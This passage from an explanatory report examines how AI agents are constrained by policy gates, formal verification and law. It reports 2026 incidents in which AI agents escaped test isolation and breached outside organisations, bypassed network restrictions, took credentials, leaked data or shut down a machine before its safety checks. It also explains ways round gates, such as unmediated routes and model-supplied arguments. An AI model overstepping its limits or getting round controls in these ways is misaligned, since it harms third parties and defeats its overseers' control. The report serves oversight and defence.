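Microsoft calls ACS "fail-closed" because errors lead to a denial. For instance, if the manifest gives the wrong location for the tool's name, ACS blocks the call. This protects against broken policies, but not against a working policy that allows too much, like the one above.

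### What the host has to supply

ACS keeps no record of earlier calls, so to enforce the transfer cap, the host has to keep a running total for each recipient and include it in every snapshot. To enforce the revocation rule, the host has to include the user's withdrawal of access. If the host leaves out either fact, ACS may approve a forbidden action even though the policy is correct.

The host program also has to act on the verdict from ACS. In the tutorial, the function that sends emails is an ordinary part of the host program, so other code there could call it without going through ACS. The developer therefore has to ensure complete mediation, meaning that ACS checks every such call.

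Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration in which a bank's customer-service agent lacked complete mediation. The bank required verified authorisation before the agent could read or change sensitive customers' data. Its deposit service had a correct, tested gate, but developers later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records without connecting them to the gate.

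Microsoft tried two remedies on 72 generated prompts. Without either, the rate of forbidden behaviour was 8 per cent. A stronger warning in the agent's instructions reduced it to 6 per cent, while an ACS rule that covered all the services reduced it to zero. Neither remedy made the agent refuse legitimate requests.

The new rule depends on each service labelling its sensitive records. If a record has no label, the published code treats it as "standard" and lets the agent read it. Developers could therefore reopen the gap if they add a service and forget to label its sensitive records.

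Microsoft also tested requests from people who falsely claimed authority. No field in the data distinguished these from legitimate requests, so the gate used a classifier. On 120 new cases, the classifier and stronger instructions each eliminated forbidden behaviour. The agent mishandled 27 per cent of legitimate requests with the classifier, the same as before, and 47 per cent with the stronger instructions. Microsoft says these synthetic tests illustrate a method and do not measure how often such failures happen in real use.

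### Cedar at Amazon's gateway

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which controls which tool calls are allowed. Tool calls pass through a gateway that checks each one against rules written in Cedar, a policy language AWS developed. The product became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

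A Cedar rule either permits or forbids certain requests. The gateway allows a call only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Unlike in Microsoft's tutorial, it therefore blocks any call that no rule covers.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only the user John may issue refunds, of "$500 or less". The Cedar version checks John's username and then tests whether

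`context.input.amount < 500`

This permits a refund of 499 but not one of exactly 500. The English rule allows both, so AWS's example contains a translation error.

The gate also does not track earlier refunds. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, these policies can use only the caller's identity and the arguments of the current call. A policy can therefore limit a single transfer to 500 but cannot enforce a daily cap. Two transfers of 300 to Ana would both pass unless the payment tool kept its own total.

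The source of each fact a rule checks also matters. John's identity comes from a login token, which the language model cannot change, but the model writes the arguments to the tool call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the arguments. If the model supplies a later date than the true one, a refund that should be blocked can go through unless the refund tool checks the date itself. The rule also uses the current time, which is not allowed according to the schema page, so one of the two documents may be out of date.

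The AWS article says enforcement covers the tool traffic routed through the gateway. If the agent can also reach the bank by another route, Cedar never receives the request. The article's description of a "single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent" therefore holds only if every route to the bank goes through the gateway.

### Checking the policy itself

Administrators can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. A program called Cedar Analysis then looks for certain errors by turning the policies into logical formulas. It can find a rule that never applies, such as one that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", or a "forbid" rule that blocks everything a "permit" rule was meant to allow.

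Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, an administrator changes a ban on bulk discounts for limited-edition products so that it applies only to orders of more than 200. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, although the extra condition makes it look stricter. For example, the new version allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one would have blocked.

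None of these checks alone would reveal the error in John's refund limit. The rule looks normal because it permits some refunds and blocks others. Comparing it with a version that says "at most 500" would show that the two differ, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem and write that version. AWS says the analysis significantly improves the accuracy of translated policies, but the article gives no figures.

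### Automated reasoning checks

AWS's automated reasoning checks assess what a model tells people, for example whether a chatbot has described a company's leave policy correctly. AWS released the checks in August 2025, promising "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025).

In AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, a language model first turns a document, such as a staff handbook, into formal rules. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the question and answer into the same formal language. A solver then checks whether the translated answer follows from the rules. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* acknowledges that the translation may contain errors and describes only the solver's step as mathematically sound.

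One of AWS's examples has this rule:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

In one example, a rule makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave if they have worked for more than 12 months. If a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they are eligible and the chatbot answers "yes", the result is "valid".

If a full-time employee has worked for only six months and the chatbot again answers "yes", the answer does not contradict the rule, because the rule specifies who is eligible but not who is ineligible. The result is "satisfiable", meaning the answer could be true or false. Rejecting the answer would require another rule that only employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible. A translator who reads "only if" as "if" would leave that rule out.

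AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the checks return findings but do not block anything. The customer's application decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask a question. In the terms used for agents, the checks are a monitor, and a developer can use their findings to build a gate. They do not protect against planted instructions, and a "valid" result does not cover facts that the policy has no variable for. For example, an answer that relies on a forged sick note may be found "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

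*VERAFI* (2025) attributes the method to Bayless and colleagues. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), their system exceeded 99 per cent soundness on their own benchmarks, so it very rarely confirmed a statement that did not follow from the policy. Soundness does not measure how many correct answers the system fails to confirm, or whether the policy matches the original document.

### Which parts have proofs

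Cedar has the strongest formal evidence of these products. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how its developers wrote a simplified version of the main components in Lean. They proved, among other properties of this version, that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule and that the order of the rules never affects the decision.

Customers do not run the Lean version. They run a program in another language, Rust, which is about nine times as long. The developers test whether the two versions agree by giving both of them millions of random inputs every day. The level of assurance therefore differs from part to part:

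| Part | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Cedar's decision rules | proofs about the Lean version |
| Cedar's production engine | random tests against the Lean version |
| Cedar's parser, which reads the policies | ordinary and random tests, but no Lean version or proofs |
| A customer's Cedar policy | automatic checks for some logical errors |
| ACS | tests that its versions for different programming languages give the same verdicts |
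| Tools and connectors | outside Cedar's proofs |
| The language model | none, and AWS advises customers to treat it as untrusted |

As of 2024, Cedar's developers had found four bugs while writing the proofs and 21 more through random testing, six of them by comparing the two versions' decisions. One of the 21 was in an outside software package for reading network addresses, which a proof about the Lean version would not have covered.

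A proof can also establish behaviour that an operator might not expect. If a Cedar rule causes an error, the engine ignores that rule. If it is a "forbid" rule, a request that it should have blocked may go through. Cedar's validator is designed to prevent this by rejecting policies that could cause type errors, such as comparing a number with a name. AWS requires AgentCore policies to pass the validator, and the developers have proved that its Lean version works for requests of the expected form.

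### When isolation failed in 2026

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached systems outside the intended boundary during training or tests. In July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were not fully isolated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

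At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

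In September, an OpenAI agent reached an outside service during training, despite restrictions on its network access. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

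These incidents show that isolation can fail at companies with large security budgets, but not how often. Outsiders learn of an incident only if somebody detects and discloses it, so a company that monitors its agents closely may appear to have more failures than one that does not. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which isolation held. Successful prevention is even harder to count, because a log of blocked requests does not show which of them would have caused harm.

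### Whether a specification would have helped

These tests needed a simple rule limiting connections to the machines set up for the test. David and colleagues' scope predicate can express this rule as a list of addresses and ports. The published accounts describe incomplete or misconfigured isolation, so the main fault seems to have been in the isolation boundary rather than the wording of the rule.

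A gate on tool calls might not have been enough either, because a program the agent is allowed to run can open its own connections, much like the command shells Moon and Varshney warned about. The rule has to apply where connections leave the machine, and the agent must not be able to change the rule.

Formal specification could still help set up that boundary. An engineer could write down the permitted connections and have a program check the network's configuration against them before a test begins. AWS says it already uses automated reasoning on network configurations. Such a check could catch a setting that allows too much, but it could miss a permitted service that passes traffic on to the internet, unless the engineer included that service in the description.

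In August 2026, after running its Azure SRE Agent in production for a year, Microsoft gave a more detailed account of a boundary that failed and how it changed. The agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. In separate incidents, it obtained a credential that the surrounding software was meant to control, sent a test image to an unapproved outside service, stored a customer's secret in its memory, and switched off a virtual machine before completing the required safety checks. Microsoft said no attacker was involved in any of these incidents.

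In the last case, a formal rule such as "switch off a machine only after all five checks have passed" would have been useful, because a gate can test that precondition exactly. However, the agent acted through a route that the approval policy did not cover, so the rule would also have had to apply to that route.

Microsoft now uses a separate virtual machine to run the code that the agent writes, and keeps the enforcement software outside that machine. Outgoing connections are blocked unless a rule permits them. Real credentials stay outside the machine, and a proxy adds a credential to a request only after checking the destination and the operation. A person must approve every change to a production system, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft is developing a guard that would let low-risk changes proceed without approval, but says this is the least settled part of the design.

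After adopting these measures, Microsoft found that an action blocked through one tool was still possible through another channel, and that an outside tool server could expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it. It says it has fixed both problems. The second shows why a boundary needs to be rechecked after it is first approved, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned about remembered permissions. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announces operating-system controls for containing agents, which would cover some routes that a gate on individual tools misses.

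## What courts, regulators and auditors have done

When a gate fails, or a firm never installed one, courts and regulators must decide who is responsible for the harm. Courts have held firms to duties as open-ended as "reasonable care" without asking for a formal specification of the AI system, while regulators have struggled to enforce a rule that consists of simple arithmetic. So far, who was bound by a duty and whether anyone checked compliance have mattered more than how precisely the duty was written.

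### A chatbot's promise about a refund

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, on another page of the website, did not allow applications after travel.

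In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body in British Columbia that hears small claims, applied a company's ordinary duty to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another.

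Air Canada gave the tribunal no account of how the chatbot worked. A screenshot of the chatbot's answer and the airline's policy page were enough evidence because they contradicted each other. A checker like AWS's automated reasoning checks might have caught the false answer if someone had formalised the refund policy, but the tribunal did not need to consider that.

The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Two arithmetic errors made the damages 20 dollars too low. The two fares in the decision add up to 1,640.36 dollars, not 1,630.36, and one of the reduced fares comes to 464.23, not 474.23. A program would have caught both errors, but it could not have decided whether Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable.

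In February 2023, three months after the purchase and a year before the decision, Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the misleading words so that it could update the chatbot. A customer's complaint, not a judgment, therefore prompted the correction. The airline already had a duty of care, which had not prevented the error.

### When one firm builds the system and another uses it

In June 2026, a German court took a similar view of Google's AI summaries of search results. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and held the company liable. It rejected the defences that users can check the summaries for themselves and know not to trust AI text blindly.

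Air Canada and Google were both answering for text on their own websites. Responsibility is less clear when an employer rejects applicants using another company's software. PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reported that a US court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells such software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as the employers' agent. "Agent" here has the legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. Under this theory, the vendor could be directly liable alongside the employers. The court did not find that the tool had discriminated when it allowed the claims to proceed.

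Product liability is another way to hold developers responsible. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in its guide *Agentic AI Part II*, expects plaintiffs to argue that an agent was defective because it lacked guardrails, needed no human approval for high-stakes actions, or had not been tested for foreseeable misuse. A court would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. The gates that Microsoft and AWS now offer could be evidence that it was, at least for simple rules such as a limit on each transfer. The firm also warns, according to PYMNTS, that what counts as reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards settle. A general duty of reasonable care could therefore come to require a gate even if no legislature specifies one. Plaintiffs already use the design argument against chatbots, but its use against agents is still largely a forecast.

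### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most closely watched case about an agent depended on the meaning of "access". Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

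Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian law. A trial court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant off Amazon's site until the case was decided, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August 2026. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It considered the assistant a tool, so the person who accessed Amazon's computers was the user. The judges also worried that a broader reading could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an AI-assisted browser.

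The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eslinger reported in December that a trial judge had dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

The judges said they were not creating a legal regime for agents, and they did not decide what would happen if a company's own servers contacted the site. Two assistants could therefore buy the same item for the same user, and only one might expose its maker to a hacking claim. An engineer can change which machine sends the request without changing what the assistant does, so this statute is poorly suited to controlling an agent's conduct.

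The ruling does not prevent Amazon from enforcing its terms of use. Ropes & Gray points to an earlier dispute in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company, hiQ, had not committed unauthorised access under the statute by copying public data from LinkedIn. A trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

### A machine-readable rule without a gate

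Amazon relied on its terms of use again on 20 September 2026, when it blocked Muse, a shopping agent made by Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. As Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out, Amazon's complaints were about Meta, but the agreement binds the shopper.

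Amazon also has machine-readable rules in a robots.txt file, which lists automated visitors by name and states which parts of the website each may fetch. Two days after the block, the file had 101 sets of rules, 100 of which barred the named visitor from the entire site. None named Muse, because Meta's documentation gives no visitor name for it.

Even a rule that named Muse could not have blocked the agent by itself. The file is a small formal specification, since a program can check whether a request complies, but visitors choose whether to obey it. They also supply their own names, so a rule that names a visitor depends on the name that visitor gives. Amazon did block access with the page that turned Muse's users away, but it still had to recognise the agent by some other means.

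### What a legal contract for an agent can add

Suppliers also use contracts to decide in advance who will bear a loss. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Shifting the loss to customers gives them more reason to install a gate, though they may know less than the supplier about how the model behaves. Such a clause does not ordinarily remove the rights of outsiders who never signed the contract.

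A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for terms that constrain the agent more directly. For the payment assistant, they might look like this:

| Clause | What a program can check | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| No recipient gets more than 500 a day | each transfer, before the money moves | whether two accounts count as one recipient, if the parties did not define this |
| A person approves every new payee | whether an approval is on record | whether the person read the request |
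| The customer may suspend the assistant at any time | whether a call comes after the suspension | whether the assistant has another route |
| The supplier records every tool call | whether numbered entries are missing | whether a call bypassed the record |
| The supplier takes reasonable care | nothing directly | whether the care was reasonable |

The first three clauses can also be written as rules in a gate, while the duty to keep records helps after a breach. Moffatt won with a screenshot, but a customer whose assistant made 4,000 transfers overnight would need the trace to show which ones broke the agreement. The parties also have to produce the agreement. Air Canada's defence based on its terms of carriage failed because it never gave the tribunal the relevant text.

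### New York City's bias audits

An audit needs a criterion to be more than an opinion, and New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has an unusually exact one. The law covers software that scores or sorts applicants for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The main figure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, this is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the city's example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 per cent), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7 = 0.84.

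Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 would comply by publishing that figure, though it might break other laws against discrimination. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb.

Small groups make the ratio unstable. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women. Their ratio is 0.79 compared with white men, the most selected group in that part of the example. Selecting one more of these women would raise the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could leave them out because they make up less than 2 per cent of the data.

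Missing data can matter even more. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated how far unknown applicants could change a ratio. If a group has *a* applicants, the tool selects *s* of them, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). The city's example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all of them were Black and the white selection rate stayed the same, the ratio of 0.84 could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, but 83 per cent of the audits they studied lacked some demographic data.

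For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers may use a different cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for the actual decision is 0.25.

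Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. In 54 per cent, at least one was above 1, which should be impossible because the most selected group is in the denominator. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some audits used invented data, including scores from a random-number generator, so they did not measure the tool's effects on real applicants. Outsiders could spot such faults without access to the software, which counts in favour of defining the ratio, but auditors did not always follow the definition.

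### Few audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began in July 2023. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer needs an audit if it gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and interviews and references 30 per cent each, but not if it uses the same software and gives the interview 40 per cent and the score 30. Employers make this judgement themselves and do not have to publish it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply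 but not those that violate the law.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The maximum penalty is 1,500 dollars per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at 547,500 dollars a year, but applicants might use a low ratio to bring a discrimination case that costs far more. In the 13 separate audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have kept them private, so the published ratios are poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

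The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department, a serious fault because enforcement depends on complaints. The city has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

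### Audits against a developer's own promises

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026, requires the companies that build the most advanced models to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026). An independent auditor checks whether each company has followed its own framework. Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on these companies, and it goes further than the other two by requiring an audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

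Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the framework and audit duties begin a year later, so no audit under the Act can yet show how well this works.

New York City prescribes the calculation but doesn't require a particular result. Illinois makes the developer's promises binding but lets the developer choose most of their wording. If a developer's framework bars models from running cyberattack tests unless the test machines have no route to the internet, an auditor can check this against network settings and connection records. If the developer promises only "appropriate isolation", the auditor has to decide what is appropriate. Violations of vague promises are harder to catch, so the law somewhat encourages developers to make them unless auditors or the attorney general reject them.

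The required topics limit this freedom. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill, lists risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of a developer's internal use of its models. The last topic is relevant to the July breach of Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents.

The penalties are small for the developers that the audit duty covers, which have more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them. A first penalty would therefore cost such a developer at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. A damaging audit report might cost it more in lost customers.

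### Safety cases

In some industries, operators must argue that a system is safe, not just record that they followed a procedure. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system in a stated setting to evidence. Britain required one for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988.

For the payment assistant, the top claim might be that no recipient can receive more than 500 a day without the user's consent. It would rest on narrower claims:

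- The gate refuses any request that would exceed the cap. The evidence is a machine-checked proof.
- Every route to the bank passes through the gate. The evidence is a review of the network and an attempt to get round it.
- The recorded totals match the money sent. The evidence is a daily comparison with bank statements.

The argument is not a proof because the last two claims rest on tests and inspection. A reviewer who is 99, 90 and 95 per cent confident in the three claims, and treats them as independent, should be about 85 per cent confident that all three hold. As with guaranteed safe AI, most of the doubt lies outside the proof, so a better search for other routes would help most.

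A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A regulator therefore needs reviewers who look for what a safety case leaves out.

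### From broad duties to technical standards in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, starts with duties about as open-ended as a duty of reasonable care. Providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also manage risks, make human oversight possible and build systems that automatically record events. Providers and the firms that use their systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

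European standards bodies are supposed to turn these duties into technical requirements. If a provider follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the duties the standard covers. The provider may use another method but must justify it. For hiring software, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside auditor.

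This arrangement lets legislators pass a law before engineers agree on the details, but the standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because companies had no standards to follow. The change took effect in July 2026, the National Law Review reported. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The part of the Act that most resembles a specification therefore has no enforcement record.

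Even when the standards are ready, most will probably describe how to test, document and manage a system, because one standard has to cover many products. A provider could follow such a standard and still have no rule that blocks a particular action.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

EU countries must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence.

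Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. This test is open-ended, but the directive makes it easier to apply by changing who has to produce the evidence.

A visitor scalded by a household robot may have a medical report but no idea why the robot poured boiling water on them. If these facts make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's trace. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively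 difficult, the visitor may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, which is much easier with a complete and reliable trace.

The directive therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records without requiring formal rules. However, it covers only certain harms to individuals: death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not count by themselves, so the directive would not normally cover a transfer above the cap, an email that reveals personal data or an unfair rejection by a hiring tool. The Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made some of those claims easier to pursue, but withdrew it in 2025.

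### After the incidents of 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, the US had no statute written specifically for hacking by AI agents. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability if those agents hack other systems. The bill is only a proposal, and criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended.

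Legal experts debated that difficulty at a panel in Washington two weeks later (Keith 2026, *Panel*). They warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. Aaron Rieke, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, argued that negligence, product liability and the ban on unfair or deceptive practices could still apply to the company's own conduct. A court considering the Hugging Face breach could ask whether OpenAI had isolated and monitored its agents adequately. The panellists saw gaps where several parties had modified an open model or where nobody intended the harm. They also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the US scheme for nuclear accidents.

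OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work before the senators announced the bill. They may have feared lawsuits, new laws, the loss of customers or another breach, but their announcements don't show which of these motivated them. Any attempt to measure deterrence has the same problem. If a firm corrects its chatbot after reading about Moffatt's case, the improvement won't appear in complaints or court records. If complaints fall from 100 a year to 60, firms may have become more careful or withdrawn their chatbots.

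Researchers could compare firms covered by a new duty with similar firms that are not covered, before and after the duty takes effect. They lack the records to do this for New York City's law. Nobody knows how many employers use hiring tools or what the tools' impact ratios were before July 2023. Wright and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.
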